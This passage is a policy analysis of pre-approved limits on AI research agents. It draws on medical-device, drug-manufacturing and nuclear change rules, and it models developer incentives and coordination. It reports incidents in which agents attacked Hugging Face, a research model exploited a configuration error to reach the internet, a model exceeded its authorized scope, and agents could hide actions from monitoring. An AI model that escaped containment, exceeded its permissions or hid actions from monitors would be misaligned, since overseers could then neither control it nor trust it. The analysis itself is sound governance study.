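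Whether refusals reduce *χ* depends on which proposals the reviewers refuse. If refusals remove the same share of gains from weak and strong agents, they slow research overall but leave *R* unchanged. Refusals reduce *R* if stronger agents propose more unusual changes and reviewers therefore refuse them more often. Burtsev's model can't show which is the case, because its numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured any of the three quantities directly.

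Delay doesn't change *R*, but it limits how fast research can accelerate. In Burtsev's model, improvements can't grow faster than ln(*R*)/*τ*, where *τ* is the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. Adding a three-month review to a six-month cycle lowers that limit by a third.

The rule that delay adds only a fixed lag can therefore fail when feedback is strong. The rule holds only if agents work at full strength while their proposals wait. If developers can't build the next generation of agents until reviewers approve the current generation's changes, every generation adds another three-month delay. Each six-month cycle then takes nine months, and after two years the developer is eight months behind instead of 2.1, even though its reviewers have approved every change.

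## How pre-approved changes have fared in medicine, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power

For years, regulators of medical devices, medicines and nuclear plants have let companies make some changes without a new approval. Their records give some idea of how often companies use this option, but much less of how much time it saves.

### Change control plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device as it exists at the time of the decision. A manufacturer that later changes the device generally has to file again, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. For most AI devices, this means a new 510(k), an application to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This system suits a hip implant better than software that might improve with each retraining on new scans.

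In April 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023, a final version in December 2024 and another in August 2025. A manufacturer submits the plan together with the device, and if the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without filing again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

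1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has gone through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained model had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. It also had to do no worse than the old version in patient subgroups, and no patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test. A plan of this kind sets a pass mark as well as a list of permitted changes. Bounds on research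 agents usually keep the test fixed, but they could also include a pass mark for safety.

The permitted changes can be fairly broad. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) mentions new types of input, retraining, changes to the model's architecture and slight changes in intended use. But a plan does not permit unrestricted replacement of the model or learning without supervision, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. The preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that manufacturers in radiology, where most AI devices are, have mainly asked for permission to retrain on new data, support more equipment and optimize the algorithm.

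### How many devices have a plan

Most AI medical devices don't have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) counts the plans among AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, and *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the results. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) counts them for 2024, and the consultancy Innolitics did so for 2025.

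| Count | Years | AI devices with a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 43 of 794 | 5.4% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 2024 | 28 of 168 | 16.7% |
| Innolitics | 2025 | 30 of 295 | 10% |

These counts can't all be right, since 28 plans in 2024 and 30 in 2025 add up to 58, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. Inconsistent FDA records are probably part of the reason. The radiology preprint found that the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for 9 of the 34 radiology AI devices with plans. The 16.7 percent also looks a little high, because the total of 168 authorizations for 2024 may be incomplete. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* lists about 279 a year since 2023.

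Use of pre-approved changes is growing, at least in radiology, where 22 of those 34 devices received clearance in 2025, the first year after the final guidance. But the share of all AI devices that use them is no higher than one in six in any count.

### Why manufacturers leave the option unused

Dabek and colleagues attribute the low uptake to "unidentified barriers". They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had all gotten plans authorized, so inexperience is probably not the main obstacle.

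A simpler explanation is that manufacturers rarely update their models. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) searched the FDA's records for updated AI devices and found only six with retrained models. A company that expects to sell the same model for years has little reason to write a plan for changing it.

The approval system may be causing the lack of updates, though. In the European Union, the paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. If American manufacturers do the same, change control plans should eventually lead to more updates, which would make the plans more attractive.

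Pre-approved plans could save substantial time. Almarie and colleagues found that the median time from submission to decision for a 510(k) in 2024 was 151 days. That figure is mostly for new devices, and an update to an existing one may take less time. But the manufacturer has to write the plan at the start, and saves time only when it makes a change that the plan covers. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* suggests that some companies may wait to see whether plans save time in practice.

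Plans also cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that foreseeing changes is often impossible for innovative AI devices. The need to foresee changes would severely limit AI research. For example, nobody could have described the transformer in a plan written in 2012.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. High-risk AI systems need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but *Article 43* exempts changes to systems that keep learning after they go on the market, if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of the changes must be. If assessors accepted a very general description, the provider would have a lot of freedom to change the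 system.

### Design spaces in drug manufacturing

Drug companies have had a comparable option for longer. ICH, an international body in which regulators and the drug industry agree on technical standards, introduced the "design space" in its Q8 guideline. A design space is a set of combinations of ingredients and process settings that the company has shown to produce a drug of the right quality. Once a regulator has approved the space, only moving outside it counts as a change, which normally requires a new approval.

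Suppose a company dries a powder before pressing it into tablets. Its experiments might show that the tablets dissolve properly if the powder is dried for 40 to 60 minutes at 50°C or for 25 to 40 minutes at 60°C. The approved region would then cover shorter drying times at higher temperatures. Separate limits of 50–60°C and 25–60 minutes would wrongly allow an hour at 60°C.

Settings-only bounds on research agents have the same problem. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so separate limits on parameters and tokens that allow both models would also allow a model as large as Gopher trained on as many tokens as Chinchilla. That model would need four to five times as much compute as either. A joint limit, set the way a drug company sets a design space, could allow both models and exclude the larger run.

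ICH later added Q12, which covers changes after approval. The company and the regulator agree on "established conditions", the parts of the manufacturing process that the company may not change without at least notifying the regulator. The company can also submit a protocol describing the tests it will run for a specific future change, such as a move to a new factory. If the tests succeed, the change usually needs a lighter form of approval. These protocols are similar to the FDA's plans for AI devices.

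Most uptake figures are for "quality by design", the broader approach to drug development that includes design spaces. Few applications used it at first. The Process Development Forum reports that the European regulator received about five a year from 2008, rising to eight, while Japan's received about three a year before a jump to 11. The approach then became much more common. Of the 271 full applications that the EU approved from 2014 to 2019, 104, or 38 percent, followed the full approach, though the share did not rise over that period. Some of the other applications used a design space without the rest of the approach, so 38 percent is only a rough guide to how many had one.

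Differences between regulators are one likely reason that more companies don't seek a design space. *Current Approaches to Design Space Development and Regulatory Applications for Drug Products* (2024), an industry survey, finds that agencies appear to vary in what they expect of a design space. ICH advises, in a document from the FDA, that quality by design does not change regional requirements. A factory often makes the same drug for several countries. If one regulator accepts the design space but another still wants to approve each adjustment, the company gains little from the first regulator's permission, even though it has paid for the experiments.

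### Screening changes at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants make far more use of pre-approved changes. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, an operator may change its plant or procedures without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first, provided that the change passes certain tests. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) describes the steps:

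1. The operator checks whether the change would alter the plant's technical specifications or fall under another regulation. If so, it leaves this process.
2. The operator screens the change for harm to the function of any system that the plant's safety report relies on. If it finds none, it records the reasons and goes ahead.
3. Otherwise, the operator writes an evaluation against eight criteria. They include whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident that the safety report analyses.
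4. If the change fails any of the criteria, the operator must apply for a license amendment.

NRC staff estimated in 2015 that operators conduct about 475 screenings a year for each reactor, of which about 5 lead to a full evaluation. Only about one change per site every ten years needs an amendment because of these criteria alone.

The estimate overstates how permissive the system is because it leaves out changes to the technical specifications, which need an amendment by another route. Operators also know the criteria and presumably redesign or drop many changes that would fail them. The figures are staff estimates, and nobody seems to have counted the changes that operators abandoned.

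The process also takes staff time. The NRC estimates the paperwork at about 16 hours for each of 95 changes a year per power-reactor license, or 1,520 hours, which is less than one full-time job. That is a small burden for a nuclear plant. But Karpathy's research agent found 20 useful changes in two days, and at 16 hours each, the records for those alone would take one person eight working weeks. An AI developer would have to automate most of the screening, and its safety team would then be relying on the software that did it.

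Under the nuclear rule, whether a change is allowed depends on how it would affect the safety report, so the rule can allow a change that nobody foresaw when the plant opened. This is a large advantage over an FDA plan. An AI developer could write a similar test that lets agents adopt any change that leaves the assumptions of the safety case intact. A new data filter might pass this test while a longer training run might fail it, regardless of which one the code treats as a setting.

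But such a test depends on judgement. NRC inspectors told the auditors that the guidance was hard to use and did not clearly define a "more than minimal" increase. One inspector with over ten years' experience had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to find out what the phrase meant. The operator, who wants the change, applies the test first, and NRC inspectors examine only a sample of the decisions afterwards.

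The best-known troubled change made under the 50.59 process is the replacement of steam generators at the San Onofre plant in California. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and the operator permanently closed both reactors the following year. The inspector general then investigated how the NRC had overseen the operator's use of the rule, and the NRC promised more training and better procedures. The case shows that a very large change can go through a process that mostly handles small ones, but it doesn't prove that the rule caused the failure, because a full license review might also have missed the design fault.

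### Whether the same incentive exists for AI developers

In all three industries, pre-approval removes a review that the company would otherwise face. Uptake probably differs largely because some companies make changes far more often than others. Nuclear operators make hundreds of changes a year and couldn't practically seek a license amendment for each, so they use the rule constantly. Makers of AI devices could save months on an update, but they update so rarely that most don't apply for a plan.

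The difference in uptake has other possible explanations. A nuclear operator can use 50.59 automatically, while a device manufacturer has to write a plan and get it authorized. The nuclear rule also covers unforeseen changes. There are too few cases to tell which of these differences matters most. But the low uptake for AI devices means that removing a review is not enough by itself to get most companies to adopt bounds.

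Companies may also prefer no review at all. In October 2025, petitioners argued that the US was falling behind Europe in radiology AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The FDA has since refused to exempt software that helps radiologists detect disease from 510(k) review, and the radiology preprint interprets that refusal as support for change control plans. If the FDA had granted the exemption, makers of that software would have had little reason to write plans.

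AI developers are already in roughly that position, because no regulator has to approve each change they make to a training pipeline. Writing a plan lets a device manufacturer avoid some reviews, but bounds would usually add a review for an AI developer. The uptake figures from medicine are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how many AI developers would adopt bounds voluntarily.

That would change if a law or a company's safety policy required human approval for every training change. Research agents could hardly work under such a rule, so pre-approval would be far more useful to their developer than to a company that retrains a lung-scan model once every several years.

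The analogy is also weak because the rules apply at different stages. A manufacturer can retrain a model in its own laboratory without the FDA's permission, and a drug company can try any drying temperature on a test batch. Both need approval only for what reaches patients. Bounds on research agents would apply earlier, to the experiments themselves. A closer copy of the medical system would let agents test any idea on small models and restrict only what goes into the models that the developer releases or uses for its own work. This would slow research much less, but it would not protect against a model that is dangerous during the experiment.

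## Whether AI developers would adopt the bounds or abandon them

An AI developer that voluntarily adopted the bounds would have to compete with rivals that had not. Its willingness to adopt them probably depends on how far behind they would leave it, compared with the existing gaps between developers.

Those gaps are small. From February 2024 to June 2026, the median stay at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index was about seven weeks. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones.

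The lag formula gives the delay to a developer's algorithms. If compute supplies half of all progress, its models fall behind by about half as much:

| Case | Lag of the models after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve everything after three months | 1.1 months | 1.1 months |
| Reviewers take three months and refuse half | 2.6 months | 4.7 months |
| The same, but agents supply a quarter of progress | 0.7 months | 1.2 months |
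| Reviewers take six months and refuse a tenth | 2.3 months | 2.7 months |

The lags in the first and third rows are within seven weeks (about 1.6 months). In the second row, the developer's models fall seven weeks behind after about six months and four months behind after about 20 months. By then, if the developer started at the frontier, its customers could download a model about as good as its best one.

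The table assumes that rivals keep their speed, but followers get some of their progress from the leader's work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that limits on American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill (train on the outputs of) and worse algorithms to steal. This helps a single bounded company much less than it helps when all the American leaders slow down together, because followers can copy one of the others.

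### When the bounds would pay for themselves

A company that cared only about speed might still adopt bounds if they prevented more months of pauses than the lag they caused. In the second row of the table, they would have to prevent more than 2.6 months of pauses in the first year and more than 2.1 months in each later year.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give a rough idea of how much delay the bounds could avert. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. In September it paused training of its most capable models and resumed after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Together these pauses lasted 25 days, or about 0.8 months, which is less than a third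 of what the bounds in the second row would have to avert. The bounds in the third row would just make up for the time they lose, but only if they had prevented both pauses entirely and each day of pause had delayed progress by a full day. Some research continued, so the delay was probably shorter.

The bounds probably wouldn't have prevented either pause, because both followed containment failures, and a list of approved optimizers doesn't restrict a model's internet access. The first pause followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes.

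Bounds could prevent a different kind of interruption. A developer might find, months into a large training run, that a new architecture hides the model's reasoning from its monitors, and have to start again with the old one. A single restart might lose more research time than the bounds do in a year. But the pauses of 2026 had other causes, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how often this would happen.

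On present evidence, speed alone doesn't justify the bounds. A developer would need another reason to adopt them, such as avoiding harm, limiting liability, complying with the law or keeping an agreement with rivals.

The main reason for bounds is to prevent harm, but most of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company that developed it. Liability makes the company pay for part of that damage. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. One reason is that a company can't pay for damage greater than everything it owns. Still, bounds might be useful in court, where a developer could present its review records as evidence of care. A developer that had ignored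 its own reviewers would be in a very bad position.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

The closest precedent for a standing limit is discouraging. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling dangerous capabilities, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, saying that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

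Under the new policy, Anthropic is still supposed to delay if it has a significant lead, until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has that lead.

A similar clause would make the bounds very easy to abandon. If a developer in the second row of the table had a seven-week lead, it would use up that lead in about six months and could then drop the bounds without breaking its own policy. A developer without a lead would never have to adopt them.

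But Anthropic has since delayed its own work voluntarily. In November 2026 it announced that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that it would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by then. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision. The delay is a real sacrifice, because six weeks is nearly as long as the median stay at the top of Epoch's index.

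Anthropic therefore seems quite willing to slow down if it can choose when and for how long, but much less willing to promise in advance to do so, which adopting bounds would require.

### Costs that developers have accepted

OpenAI has also given up more than 25 days of training. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks) for several weeks. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company later limited its employees' use of one model and postponed the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that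 detect misuse.

Some of the burdens developers have accepted are permanent. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. Help Net Security reports that this adds an estimated 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a trained model). If algorithms improve 3× a year, a developer whose reviewers approve everything after a three-month delay would also need about 20 percent more compute to make up for the delay. The two increases are not quite equal, since OpenAI's applies to only part of its compute, but they are similar enough to suggest that a developer could tolerate fairly loose bounds with quick review.

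Two recent steps resemble bounds more directly. OpenAI has proposed that safety cases should precede frontier training runs, and a safety case would presumably have to describe the run's methods. Anthropic, according to Mathur, now assesses the safety and monitorability of "significant algorithmic advances" before using them in training. Humans therefore review out-of-bounds changes when they are about to enter a large model, and any change that falls short of "significant" is approved in advance. Small experiments would not need review, as under the medical rules.

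Both companies want to keep agents in research. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher among its goals, along with finding ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". Bounds with human review are one way to keep people involved.

### Whether short pauses predict tolerance of a standing limit

A pause after an incident is easier to accept than a standing limit because everyone can see why it began and engineers can end it by fixing the fault. In August, OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", in a statement quoted by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. During its September pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training.

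Bounds have no such end. If reviewers refuse some changes permanently, the lag grows every month. The bounds will also look more unnecessary the better they work, because there may be no recent incident to remind the company why it accepted them.

A better test is what companies do when they adopt a standing rule. Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legal "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. It recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, though it may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

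The 14-day wait is a small concession. The Straits Times also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. At that ratio, 14 days of research without any AI would produce about seven days' worth of the usual progress, so the wait would set research back by at most about a week for each new model. The delay would probably be much shorter, because the previous model can keep working during the wait. By the same calculation, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set research back by at most 30 to 45 days, which is uncomfortably close to seven weeks.

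Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks that even a 14-day wait would effectively limit the "recursive" part of self-improvement, since a new model could no longer start work on its successor without a period of review.

Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* interprets the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. That is plausible, as Anthropic had gone public the same month and its shares had briefly fallen below their initial price. The behavior of rivals also seems to matter a lot, since Amodei would accept a delay four to six times as long if the law imposed it on everyone.

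METR's figure also helps to choose a row in the table of lags. If AI help nearly doubles the pace, AI accounts for almost half of Anthropic's progress. Much of that help is probably writing code for ideas that humans had, and bounds on agents' proposals would not affect that work. Agents' own proposals therefore probably account for well under half of the progress, so the third row is more realistic than the second for now.

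### How bounds lapse without repeal

A developer can abandon its bounds without announcing it. It can add items to the approved list until the list covers almost everything, or grant exceptions so often that engineers come to expect them. Its reviewers can also keep approving proposals while reading them less and less carefully.

All of these make research faster. In the lag formula, a longer list raises the share of gains inside the bounds. If that share rises from 30 to 65 percent, the lag halves. Cursory approval shortens the delay and reduces refusals. A manager who watches only research speed would see the bounds slowing research less and might conclude that the company had learned to run them well. Some of the improvement might be genuine, because a new component can prove safe and belong on the list, but the manager can't tell genuine improvement from looser bounds by speed alone.

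Exceptions are hard to avoid because some of them are sensible. Once Anthropic has cleared a model for internal use, its 14-day wait does not apply to work on security, alignment and safety, which few people would want to delay. But a better reward program for reinforcement learning can make a model both safer and more capable, and a researcher in a hurry would naturally classify it as safety work. Anthropic's review of algorithmic advances leaves similar room for exceptions, because it covers "significant" advances and somebody has to decide which ones count.

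The backlog makes cursory approval likely. If a fully occupied review team receives four times as many proposals, it can keep up only by spending a quarter of the time on each. OpenAI's monitoring rule partly guards against this, since staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't determine within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Under an equivalent rule for bounds, a proposed change would remain disallowed until someone explicitly approved it. This default would prevent changes from going through because reviewers ran out of time, but reviewers could still approve proposals just to clear the queue.

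A rule can also fail if agents can get around its enforcement. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

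Promises to outsiders can also weaken. In September, Anthropic committed itself to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the companies, praises the commitment but thinks it has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because full access is expensive and would expose the companies' intellectual property. This is his judgement, not a measurement, but promises commonly weaken in the way he describes, through restrictions that each have a reasonable explanation, without anyone repealing the promise.

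A developer could detect some of this fairly easily by recording how many changes it adds to the list, how long reviewers spend on each proposal, how many proposals they refuse and how often managers override them. It could also slip a few deliberately bad proposals into the queue. If reviewers approved most of them, the developer would know that they were barely enforcing the bounds.

### Two developers and the value of a lead

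Both Amodei and OpenAI say they would do more if their rivals did the same. An invented example makes it clearer when that would be enough. Suppose two equally strong developers each decide whether to keep their bounds. If either drops them, both lose 3 units through the greater risk of a disaster. If only one drops them, it also takes 2 units of business from the other. Developer A's results are:

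| | B keeps its bounds | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its bounds | 0 | −5 |
| A drops them | −1 | −3 |

Developer A does best by keeping its bounds if developer B keeps them and abandoning them if B does. Both would keep their bounds if each could be sure the other would too, so all they need is a reliable way to check each other's compliance.

Now suppose the business at stake is worth 4 units. If B keeps its bounds, A gains 1 by dropping its own. If B drops them, A loses 3 by dropping its own and 7 by keeping them. A should therefore drop its bounds whatever B does, and B should do the same. Both then end up worse off than if both had kept their bounds. Checking no longer helps by itself, so the developers would also need a penalty of more than 1 unit for breaking the agreement.

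The smaller the lag, the less business a developer risks losing. Verification alone could therefore be enough to keep developers within looser bounds with quick review, but tight bounds would probably need a law with penalties.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down. The first team to finish wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of a disaster. The danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also grows when the teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to neglect safety. The model has a single winner, so it fits a race to the first superintelligence better than a market in which the leader keeps changing.

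That result is awkward for one current proposal. *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word, together with other evaluations, and has promised to publish its own figures. Publication would help rivals check whether a company had stayed below a threshold, but it would also show them how close the race is.

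Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity also fails to capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have missed step-by-step reasoning, the most important advance of 2024, while bounds that excluded new training stages would have caught it.

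### Agreements among developers

Slowing down together has wide support inside the companies. More than 1,100 AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 letter asking the US government to help pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief (2026). This support is for pacing in general and doesn't commit anyone to a particular list of permitted changes.

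In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at global coordination. He argues that a coordinated slowdown, which would not mean halting training, would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes that companies that agree to limit their pace may break competition law, so governments might have to grant limited antitrust exemptions.

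The November essays differ mainly over enforcement. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want standards that the companies agree on, but Diario TI points out that they don't say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the standards. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties could block training and deployment. By the logic of the two-developer example, OpenAI's approach could work only if little business is at stake, and even then someone would have to check compliance.

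The prospects for a law are uncertain. CyberScoop reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority if Democrats won a majority. They then won it. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). As of December 2026, Amodei's five principles are still an outline and do not include a pre-approved list of training changes, though a regulator that could block training might well ask for one.

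An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes steps that developers could follow without waiting for a law. When a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some work and other developers are notified. They pause related work, and everyone resumes once safety thresholds are met. In its weakest version, the scheme is voluntary and relies on public pressure.

A developer can announce that its model failed a test without revealing how it trained the model. Disclosure is harder under bounds, because a developer that tells rivals its reviewers have refused a new kind of architecture has to say what the architecture is. A less careful rival may then try it, and the developer has also given away an invention that it might later get permission to use.

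Compliance with the bounds would probably be harder to verify than compliance with a full training pause. During a pause, processors stand idle or run other work, which an inspector could probably see. Breaking the bounds may take only a few lines of code in a private repository. Evaluators would need to read the training code to find those lines, but companies are guarding that information more closely. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more of its research into restricted computing environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. An evaluator might be able to work inside such an environment and report only whether the developer had kept to the list of approved changes.

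### Steering progress towards compute

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends rather than predicts a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, with the aim of delaying superintelligence until 2040. The plan favors larger training runs over new algorithms. It would also remove the secrecy altogether by making companies publish their research, so that others can see what they are doing and governments can ban methods they consider unsafe.

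This amounts to industry-wide bounds under which developers may scale up known designs, but new kinds of design are open to challenge. Because the limits apply to everyone, a developer that keeps to them doesn't fall behind its rivals. Publication also weakens the incentive to look for a breakthrough, since the company that found one couldn't keep it secret.

On the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the scenario would do nothing to stop research that might find a fundamentally more efficient learning method. If such a method worked on modest hardware, limits on data centers would no longer help, and publication would spread it to everyone. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research, much as they restrict knowledge about nuclear weapons.

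The first part of the objection is overstated, because the plan includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. Another commenter thought the danger was limited, since about 90 percent of past algorithmic progress depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar figure of 88 percent. But both figures cover only methods that researchers have already found, and a new paradigm might be different.

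The worry about publication is harder to answer. Without the scenario's rules, a company that refuses to use a dangerous method can keep it private. The rules would make both the refusal and the method public, so a secret project could use a method that honest developers had agreed not to use. An author of the scenario replied that he was open to stricter limits on sharing if the political will appeared, but worried that they would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases. Another participant pointed out that if two governments shared the secret, either could run the method without the other knowing.
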